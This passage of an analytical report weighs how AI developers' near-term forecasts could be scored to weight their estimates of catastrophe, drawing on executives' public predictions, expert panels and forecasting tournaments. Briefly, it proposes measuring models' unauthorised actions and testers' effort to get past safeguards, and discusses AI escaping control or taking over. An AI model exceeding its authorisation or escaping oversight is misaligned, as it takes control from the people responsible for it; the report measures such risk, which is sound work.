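| 1 | Highest first-attempt score on 300 unpublished software problems, audited for errors | All developers | Outside evaluator |
| 2 | Task length at which the strongest model succeeds 80% of the time, with cheating counted as failure | Each rival | Outside evaluator |
| 3 | Share of an unpublished set of security challenges that the strongest model solves without help | Each rival | Government institute |
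| 4 | Lowest cost at which any released model solves half the problems in question 1 | All developers | Outside evaluator |
| 5 | Average probability, from 20 specialists, that the strongest model meets a fixed definition of severe biological risk | Each rival | The specialists |
| 6 | Increase in the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task when they have a model's help | All developers | Controlled trial |
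| 7 | Working hours that expert testers need to get past the strongest model's safeguards | Each rival | Government institute |
| 8 | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs of a fixed set of tests | Each rival | Outside evaluator |
| 9 | Serious incidents in first reports to the AI Office from January to March 2027 | All signatories | AI Office, if it agrees to publish the total |
| 10 | Median number of days from the start of an incident to its public disclosure, for incidents disclosed from January to March 2027 | All developers | Independent referee |

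Each developer answers five questions once and the other five twice, once for each of its two rivals. That makes 15 answers, the minimum Hanea and Nane recommend for a panel with up to 35 target questions. Questions 1, 4 and 6 still favour a developer that is about to release the best model, so the analyst should also calculate the weights without them. The answer to question 9 may be a very small number, and question 10 has no answer if nobody discloses an incident.

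Answers within each family will tend to be correlated. Suppose questions 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10 each share a common cause, with correlations of 0.5 within a family and none between families. By Calleo's formula, the 15 answers then count as about eight independent ones. If all 15 were about capabilities, they would count as fewer than four.

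## What record of checkable forecasts do AI developers have?

AI developers have almost no record that the classical model could score. Their leaders often say what AI will do and by when, and several of those dates have passed. But the statements rarely include a probability, and sometimes the company that made the forecast also decides whether it came true. Some employees of AI companies do give numerical forecasts to an expert panel at the Forecasting Research Institute. A search in October 2026 found no published figures on those employees' accuracy.

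### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted when AI would be writing 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

The six months ended in September 2025. Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code Amodei meant and which code counts, and he had specified neither. A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumed he meant only Anthropic's code. It estimated, from Amodei's public remarks and from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote about half the code merged into the company's shared code base.

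Later figures also measured different things. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a figure for the whole company.

| Date | Source | Code that counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
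| September 2025 | Amodei | Code at Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |
| January 2026 | Cherny, in Nolan | His own code | 100% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% |

AI probably still wrote less than 90% of Anthropic's merged code fourteen months after the forecast, since "over 80%" would be an odd way to report a share above 90%. Others had already judged the forecast a failure. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks it false, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave it an F when the news site The Information asked. Claude has no special access to Anthropic's code, though, and was presumably going by public reports. Amodei said that autumn that the forecast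 was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

Amodei's forecast got the direction right but the date wrong. Anthropic says that AI's share of its merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected slow change was further off than Amodei. He would get no credit for being closer under the classical model, because its calibration score ignores how far outside a range the true value falls.

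Scoring the forecast requires guessing how confident he was. Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to imply a median of about 4.5 months, and so a probability of about 65% by six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42. The score would be 0.25 if he meant 50% and 0.81 if he meant 90%.

The post's author had expected the forecast to fail, and estimates he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. A forecaster beats a rival by one bit if he gave twice the probability to what actually happened, and each further doubling adds another bit. If Amodei gave failure a probability of 35%, a rival who gave it 75% wins by log₂(0.75/0.35) = 1.1 bits.

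### Forecasts that say "may"

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated it as settled that they had not. Other leaders have used wording similar to Altman's.

| Speaker | Forecast | Stated confidence | Outcome |
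|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human in 2025 | "probably" | Mostly false, according to Taylor |
| Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | Agents join the workforce in 2025 | "may" | Did not happen, according to Newport |
| Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code in twelve months | "may" | Not at Anthropic, by its own figure for May 2026 |
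| Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | Anthropic's models reach safety level ASL-3 in 2025 | "may" | Anthropic applied the level's protections in May 2025 |

No outcome can disprove a forecast that something "may" happen. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how to score Altman's forecast, because the score depends on the probability he privately gave it. If he gave it a 20% chance, its failure earns him a Brier score of 0.04, which is very good. If he gave it 70%, the score is 0.49, nearly twice the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50%.

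The row on ASL-3 has the same problem, although it looks like a success. Anthropic uses this level for models that could, for example, let an unskilled person do work on biological weapons that now takes a PhD in virology. Anthropic said it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and it had not determined that the model had reached the level. A scorer could therefore count the forecast as correct or leave it unresolved.

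Taylor also lists a forecast that did include a number. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36. But this was one person's post, and a company's record can't rest on what individuals happen to post online.

Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Such admissions are rare, but without an earlier number nobody can say how large his error was. Taylor quotes Zuckerberg's 2025 guess that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's projects within 12 to 18 months. That forecast has a deadline, but outsiders can't check it because only Meta can count the code.

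Leaders' own summaries of their records are also hard to use. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year or two, but an error of two years in three would be large. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that in 2019 he and others had expected AI models to be earning billions of dollars and helping with programming within five years. Both happened, but people tend to remember the forecasts that came true, so a fair record has to start from a list written down beforehand.

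Even a complete list of public forecasts would be a biased sample, because a developer that publishes no forecasts can't get a bad score. Taylor also found that most of the forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI's progress, and she points out that people who expect dramatic change are most likely to make notable short-term forecasts.

### Goals and product announcements

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached this goal "according to our measurements".

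A goal is different from a forecast. A company can sensibly aim for something it thinks has a 30% chance of working, and it can put more staff and computing power into the effort if it falls behind. Reaching the goal shows that OpenAI is good at building such systems, which is useful to know, but it is only weak evidence that the company's probability estimates are right.

It is also hard to check whether OpenAI reached the goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no required success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether its researchers' tasks had succeeded, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But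 among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once, and those tasks are shorter than the multi-day tasks in the definition. An outside judge could accept all these figures and still disagree with OpenAI about whether it reached the goal.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

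Some statements about the future are closer to marketing than to forecasting. Early in 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world that year, such as filling out forms and booking hotels. He may have believed it, but he was describing what his company planned to sell and his job was to interest customers, so a scorer should not treat the statement as his best estimate.

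OpenAI could turn its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, into a seed question. It could state now, as 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, what share of 200 research tasks its best system will finish without help by that date. Each task would take a skilled person about three days, and outside researchers would choose the tasks and judge the results. OpenAI's rivals could answer the same question.

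### Why a date range is not enough

Amodei's "three to six months" looks like a range, but Cooke's formulas also require the probability he assigned to it. If three and six months were his 5% and 95% quantiles, the true value falls in his top bin, because AI was not writing 90% of the code by September. If six months was his median, the true value might still fall below his 95% quantile. If he meant the range as the middle half of his distribution, his answer doesn't fit the standard four bins.

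The formula also shows how little one forecast can prove. With a single seed in the top bin,

*T* = 2 × ln(1/0.05) = 5.99

and the calibration score is 0.11. If the true value had landed next to his median, the score would have been 0.66. So even on the reading that is worst for Amodei, one miss would not push him below a cut-off of 0.05.

An analyst would also have to decide whose forecasts count as the company's. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Four days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners were two, three or maybe four years away. An arrival in 2028 would fit his forecast but be later than Anthropic's.

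Amodei gave that forecast a probability of 70 or 80%, so it is one of the few statements by a developer's leader that anyone could score as it stands. At 75%, its Brier score will be 0.06 if it comes true and 0.56 if it doesn't. But the answer may not come until March 2029, and the judges will first have to agree on what counts as being as intelligent as a Nobel Prize winner.

Vague forecasts can also be too cautious without anyone noticing. Taylor quotes OpenAI's expectation that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. If AI makes a large one, the forecast still counts as correct, even though OpenAI underestimated the technology.

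Developers can make precise forecasts when they want to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training ended, OpenAI also registered a prediction of GPT-4's success on a set of coding problems. The predictions were mostly close, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI gave single numbers without ranges and published them together with the outcomes, but it was predicting specific quantities and did so before it knew the answers.

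Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities also contains forecasts of when future models would pass its tests. But the company commissioned them from outside professional forecasters. If the forecasts prove accurate, those forecasters deserve the credit, and Google DeepMind's own risk estimates should get no extra weight.

### Ratings in words

Developers also describe risk in words. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic rated risk as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. The change suggests that Anthropic thought the risk had grown, but it doesn't show by how much.

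It is hard to think of an event in those two months that would have shown "very low" to be wrong. A catastrophe would have been strong evidence against it, but nearly as strong against "low". An uneventful summer fits both ratings. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July might count against "very low", or the rating might not cover events of that kind. Readers can't settle this afterwards unless the developer says beforehand which events its rating implies are unlikely.

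A linear pool can't use a word either, so the analyst has to replace it with a number. Suppose developer A in the original example had answered "very low" instead of 0.2%, while B and C still said 10% and 2%. With the same performance weights, reading "very low" as 0.1% gives a pooled estimate of 0.73%, and reading it as 1% gives 1.3%. Choosing the higher number would nearly double the result, and the analyst couldn't use any seed question to find out which one A meant.

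A developer could fix most of this in a sentence or two by giving the range of probabilities that each word covers and adding a forecast that follows from the rating, such as the number of unauthorised actions it expects in 1,000 outside test runs. That wouldn't test the probability of catastrophe, but a developer that called the risk "very low" and then had ten times as many unauthorised actions as it expected would need to explain the difference.

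### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already collects much of the data the classical model needs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that started in June 2025 and about once a month asks five or six questions, each with detailed rules for settling it. The institute pays participants a fixed amount plus rewards that depend on a proper scoring rule. At launch, 76 of the panel's 339 experts worked in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

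For uncertain quantities, panel members give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Cooke's calibration score can handle these if each bin's expected share changes to 0.25. With 20 seed questions, each bin then has five expected observations, which satisfies the rule of thumb that panels with 5% and 95% quantiles usually have to relax. But quartiles don't show how an expert handles outcomes they consider very unlikely, and most developers consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

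The twenty people work at five companies, an average of four each, and may not be typical. People at the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those the institute invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues give the laboratories' staff more weight to make up for this, but weighting doesn't correct the results if those who declined would have answered differently. The members also answer for themselves, not for their companies, and an engineer at Meta may never have seen the estimates that the company's leaders use.

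Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of the expert groups as questions come due. Their paper compares only members of the public by accuracy. They matched 832 of them to their scores on 24 earlier questions, such as what Meta's share price would be on a given day, and split them into two equal groups, one more accurate than the other. The two groups gave statistically indistinguishable answers for half of the 68 forecasts about AI. For the rest, the more accurate group expected less progress than the other group slightly more often than it expected more.

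Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. Industry experts as a group may therefore turn out about as accurate as other experts. Individuals differed far more, with disagreement between experts accounting for about half the total variation in the forecasts, so individual accuracy scores could still vary widely.

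One early result was far from the panel's forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader commented that this was five problems out of 15, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The institute said it looked forward to identifying the panel members who had been most accurate on questions like this.

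### What an analyst could score now

Of the public statements by developers' leaders discussed here, only Amodei's forecast about code has come due and has a reasonably clear answer. Scoring it requires guessing what probability he had in mind. A search found no question that two developers had both answered with a number, and nobody can rank the developers without such a question.

Developers missed an easy chance to start a record in the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI analysed. Ten of its eleven questions now have answers, though one is open to dispute. A company that had filled in the form would have about as many scored answers as experts in many of Cooke's studies. About 73% of the 421 respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, so some may work for developers, but a search found no results by employer. One question was about the combined annualised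 revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and each company knew its own part of that total. The median forecast was $16 billion and the answer was $30.4 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute could calculate scores for the 20 LEAP members at leading companies without asking them anything new, since its first questions came due at the end of 2025. Averages by company would be less useful, because four people are too few to represent a company and some might be identifiable.

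Building a record for each company would require every developer to answer the same questions officially, with quantiles or probabilities that nobody could revise later, and an outside judge to assess the answers. With the sample set of ten questions, three developers would have the start of such a record by the end of April 2027.

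## Does skill on near-term questions show whose catastrophe estimate to trust?

Nobody knows yet. In the largest study so far, people who forecast near-term events well gave much the same estimates of catastrophe as people who forecast them badly. Weighting the forecasters by accuracy would therefore hardly have changed the group's estimate. The study can't show whose estimates were right, because the catastrophe questions run until 2100. Older forecasts of world politics, which researchers could check after 25 years, suggest that expertise can improve forecasts that far ahead on one subject but not on another.

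### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held this tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields related to existential risk, with 80 in one group and 89 in the other, though accounts disagree on which was larger. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made their own forecasts, discussed them online with others in their own group, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. They could earn money by persuading others.

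Few of them changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives these median estimates for all causes together:

| | Catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.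 A record can therefore identify people who forecast badly, but here it did little to separate superforecasters from specialists.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
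| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress.

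The specialists were wrong too, but they gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Treating each group as one forecaster and weighting it by the probability it gave to these outcomes would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1 across the four questions. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four outcomes. If they count as one question, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

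The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the specialists' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but their error was about half the specialists'. An analyst would have given more weight to the group with the higher catastrophe estimates after scoring only the AI questions, and to the other group after scoring only these climate questions.

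Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

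Weighting catastrophe estimates by near-term accuracy would have given the no-change rule more weight than a typical human participant on the panel, even though the rule assigns every catastrophe a probability of zero. Questions about slow-moving quantities reward people for expecting things to go on as before, but people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe disagree about whether things will go on as before.

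### What a correlation near zero does to the weights

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. It describes all the correlations as close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A short formula shows what this implies for a pooled estimate:

weighted average = plain average + *r* × *c* × *s*

Here *r* is the correlation between the weights and the estimates, *c* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and *s* is the standard deviation of the estimates. If *r* is 0.05, *c* is 1, and *s* is 10 percentage points, weighting moves the pooled estimate by half a percentage point.

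With only three developers, chance alone can produce a large correlation between scores and estimates. Even if the two are unrelated, the best scorer will have the lowest estimate and the worst scorer the highest one time in six. That was the pattern in the original example, where the performance weights lowered the pooled estimate from 4.1% to 0.79%. The reverse pattern, which raised it to 7.4%, is equally likely. So if developers resemble the tournament's participants, a performance-weighted estimate could differ greatly from the plain average just by chance.

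None of this tests whether skill on near-term questions carries over to catastrophe estimates, because nobody knows which of those estimates were closest to the truth. Skill could even carry over strongly without producing any correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how high their estimates are. Suppose the best-supported estimate is 5%, accurate forecasters' estimates are spread evenly between 4% and 6%, and inaccurate forecasters' are spread evenly between 0% and 10%. Both groups have the same average, so the correlation is zero, yet an accurate forecaster's estimate is much more trustworthy. To find this pattern, an analyst would have to check whether accurate forecasters' estimates lie closer together than everyone else's, but close agreement could also mean that they share a mistake.

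Noise can also hide a real correlation. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk estimates)

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing, such as one person's scores on two similar sets of 38 questions. If reliability is 0.4 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the risk estimates, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.17 on average. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the specialists dropped out. Counting only the roughly 110 who remained would raise the threshold to 0.19. With these assumed reliabilities, the study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

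Raising the reliability of the scores from 0.4 to 0.8 would take about 230 similar questions, and more if the same unexpected events affected many of them. The participants were also unusually capable, which makes any link between skill and risk estimates harder to see than in a more varied group.

The risk estimates may have a reliability below 0.8. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody on the tournament's panel took the same test.

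Still, with the same reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as about 0.28, which a study of this size would usually have detected. The tournament is therefore decent evidence against a strong link between near-term accuracy and high or low estimates of catastrophe, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

### Agreement about next year, disagreement about catastrophe

Two forecasters who give the same answers to every seed question get the same score, no matter how far apart their estimates of catastrophe are. In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI disagreed widely about extinction, but the organisers found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators.

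Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people seek evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them. That may also be true of people with very low estimates. A less critical explanation is that some people may expect ordinary progress for several years, then great danger once AI systems can do most research without human help. Their forecasts for next year would look like a sceptic's, so being right about next year would not favour either view.

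The institute later brought together 22 people with very different views of the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They searched for better questions, ones that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Such questions would be more useful than another set of test scores, since both sides would at least expect the answers to bear on the risk.

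The website AI Digest's 2025 survey of AI forecasts provides a similar comparison. Half of its 421 respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. These respondents forecast faster progress on tests than the others, for instance in mathematics. But Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions about AI research skills. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. The average was −0.014 for people with shorter timelines and 0.059 for those with longer ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

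Epoch AI sorted people by when they expected such machines, not by how dangerous they thought the machines would be. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that the machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, so the sample had few sceptics for comparison. The survey still shows that one year of good forecasts can leave a major disagreement about AI unresolved.

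Strong forecasters also disagree about catastrophe. A reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* contrasts two figures. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in public contests, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 if no other catastrophe comes first. The figure from the XPT, a forecasting tournament, was 2.13% for AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. An AI takeover need not kill anyone, but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole twelvefold gap. An analyst who trusted only people with excellent records would still have to choose between these estimates.

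### Predicting what other people think

While the long-term questions remain unresolved, the institute has tried another sign of reliability, which is how well participants predict one another's forecasts. It paid bonuses based partly on the results. Those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also report that strong believers in AI risk expected other people's long-term estimates to be higher than they were.

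These results could arise simply because people with low estimates resembled the majority. They would then give an analyst no reason to favour the lower estimates on the theory that people who understand their opponents' views have considered more of the arguments. Suppose seven of ten participants put a risk at 1% and three put it at 30%, and everyone guesses that the typical answer is the same as their own. Only the seven are right about the typical answer, although nobody has shown any insight. If most estimates in the group were high, the people with high estimates would be right instead.

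An analyst could check for this by asking developers to predict the answers of a group they disagree with. A developer that rates the risk at 0.2% would predict the answers of a more worried developer, and vice versa. Accurate predictions would show that a developer understands the other view. They may not show that its own estimate is closer to the truth, because that again depends on whether skill at these predictions carries over to estimating the risk of catastrophe.

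### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The longest relevant record is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. His team scored the last of these forecasts in 2022.

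| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Specialists in the subject | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than the others on their subject. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. So even within world politics, whether expertise improved long-range forecasts depended on the subject.

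The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question much closer to AI catastrophe.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Giving all the weight to the 11 specialists would have lowered the group's 25-year estimate from about 16% to 11%, but its 100-year estimate only from about 41% to 40%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecasts well can't reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097, because the better forecasters gave nearly the same answers as everyone else. The specialists have better scores on nuclear war so far only because no such war occurred. If one had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

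The groups may agree about the longest period partly because people often underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up. If the risk is the same every year, an 11% chance over 25 years becomes 37% over a century, and an 18% chance becomes 55%. The specialists' answer of 40% was close to the first figure, but the others' answer of 42% was well below the second, so this mistake may have hidden a difference between the groups.

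Accuracy on one question may be a poor guide to accuracy on a related one, and another finding suggests why. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher estimates of the chance of nuclear war within a century (a correlation of 0.77), but their estimates of the chances that particular countries would get nuclear weapons were no higher or lower than anyone else's. Forecasts of proliferation were also almost unrelated to forecasts of war. A test on proliferation therefore left out the belief that most influenced people's estimates of nuclear war. For AI, the corresponding belief might be about how hard it is to keep a very capable system under control.

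The study is small and its data are rough. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, and nobody has comparable 25-year forecasts for it.

### Why skill might carry over, and why it might not

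The best argument that skill on near-term questions carries over to catastrophe estimates is that some people are better forecasters, and earlier results can identify them, as they did the superforecasters. Careful forecasters look for comparable cases and notice when they are too sure, and those habits should help on any question. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it an open problem to extend methods based on track records to questions that won't be resolved for a long time.

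Skill also more plausibly transfers when the seeds and the target depend on the same causes. The proliferation specialists presumably knew which governments wanted nuclear weapons and could build them, and this knowledge stayed useful for decades. A developer that understands why models exceed their instructions should be better at predicting how often the next model will do so, and perhaps at judging whether a much stronger one could escape control. A developer that is badly wrong about the next model has at least shown that its understanding is incomplete.

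However, people may answer the two kinds of question differently. A forecaster can predict next year's test score by extending a line on a graph. No such line exists for an event that has never happened, so an estimate of catastrophe has to rest on arguments about how future systems will behave and how people will respond. Skill on near-term questions may therefore not carry over to catastrophe estimates. Cooke found that skill on almanac questions did not predict skill on professional ones, though those two kinds of question differ much less.

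The other difficulty is the lack of feedback. Superforecasters developed or demonstrated their skill by making many forecasts and learning the outcomes. There has been no series of AI catastrophes to learn from, and the people who are best at estimating the risk may have had no chance to show it. A developer can correct errors in how it forecasts test scores within a year, but it could hold a mistaken view of catastrophe for as long as none occurs.

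The arguments that forecasting skill carries over to catastrophe estimates seem stronger for near-term questions about unauthorised actions or failed safeguards than for those about mathematics or coding. This is a judgment about mechanisms, based on the first group sharing more causes with catastrophe. The tournament's overall accuracy score can't show whether questions more closely related to catastrophe would be a better guide, because it combined AI questions with ones about climate technology and weapons.

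### Capabilities and consequences

A middle position is to use seeds for only part of the estimate. They could inform how soon AI systems will have dangerous capabilities, but not the chance of catastrophe once they do. For a single planned system, the estimate then has two factors:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the system has dangerous capabilities × chance of catastrophe if it does

This assumes that a system without those capabilities can't cause a catastrophe. Suppose the three developers in the original example reached their estimates this way:

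| Developer | Chance of dangerous capabilities | Chance of catastrophe if the system has them | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 2% |

A and B differ by a factor of 2.5 about capabilities and a factor of 20 about what follows from them. The seed questions would address the smaller disagreement. Equal weights for both factors give 3.2%. Using performance weights for the first factor only gives 27% × 8.7%, or about 2.3%, and using them for both gives 0.6%. (The 3.2% and 0.6% differ from the earlier 4.1% and 0.79% because pooling each factor separately ignores that B is high on both.) Most of the reduction from performance weighting therefore came from applying the seed scores to a question unlike the seed questions.

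The AI Digest survey offers some support for the split. Respondents could add 80% ranges to their forecasts, and between 35% and 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Across the five tests of AI skills, 81% of the ranges contained the true value, almost exactly the 80% expected. For the companies' revenue and public concern about AI, only 65% did. The ranges were therefore well calibrated for test scores but overconfident about AI's effects. However, the survey covered only seven outcomes, and one surprising revenue result accounts for much of the difference.

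An answer about capabilities can directly change a risk estimate, as it does for biological risk. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "High" during 2025. Many doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help, which Epoch AI counts as a mistake. It sees the same mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated the help that AI would give. Someone who gave a low risk of an AI-assisted attack because the capability seemed years away should raise that estimate when the capability arrives. This requires no weights, because the answer to the seed question has changed the first factor for everyone. Whether such help would lead to an attack is a separate question, which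 depends on who wants to carry one out and what would stop them.

The two factors are harder to separate than they look in the formula. If dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, developers and governments have less time to prepare, so the second factor may rise with the first. Some seeds, such as how many hours testers need to get past a model's safeguards, also bear on the second factor, so excluding them from it altogether would be too strict. But nobody has shown how much weight they should get there, and a developer could predict those hours accurately and still be wrong about what happens once someone gets past the safeguards.

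Even for the first factor, test scores are an imperfect guide. Epoch AI points out that people can expect the same rise in test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will match human workers, because they disagree about how much the tests measure. Someone who forecasts scores well may therefore misjudge when an AI system could run a laboratory or a cyberattack by itself.

The tournament will test this better in 2030, when its next group of questions comes due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also did so over five to eight.

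## Can an estimate of a very rare event be checked at all?

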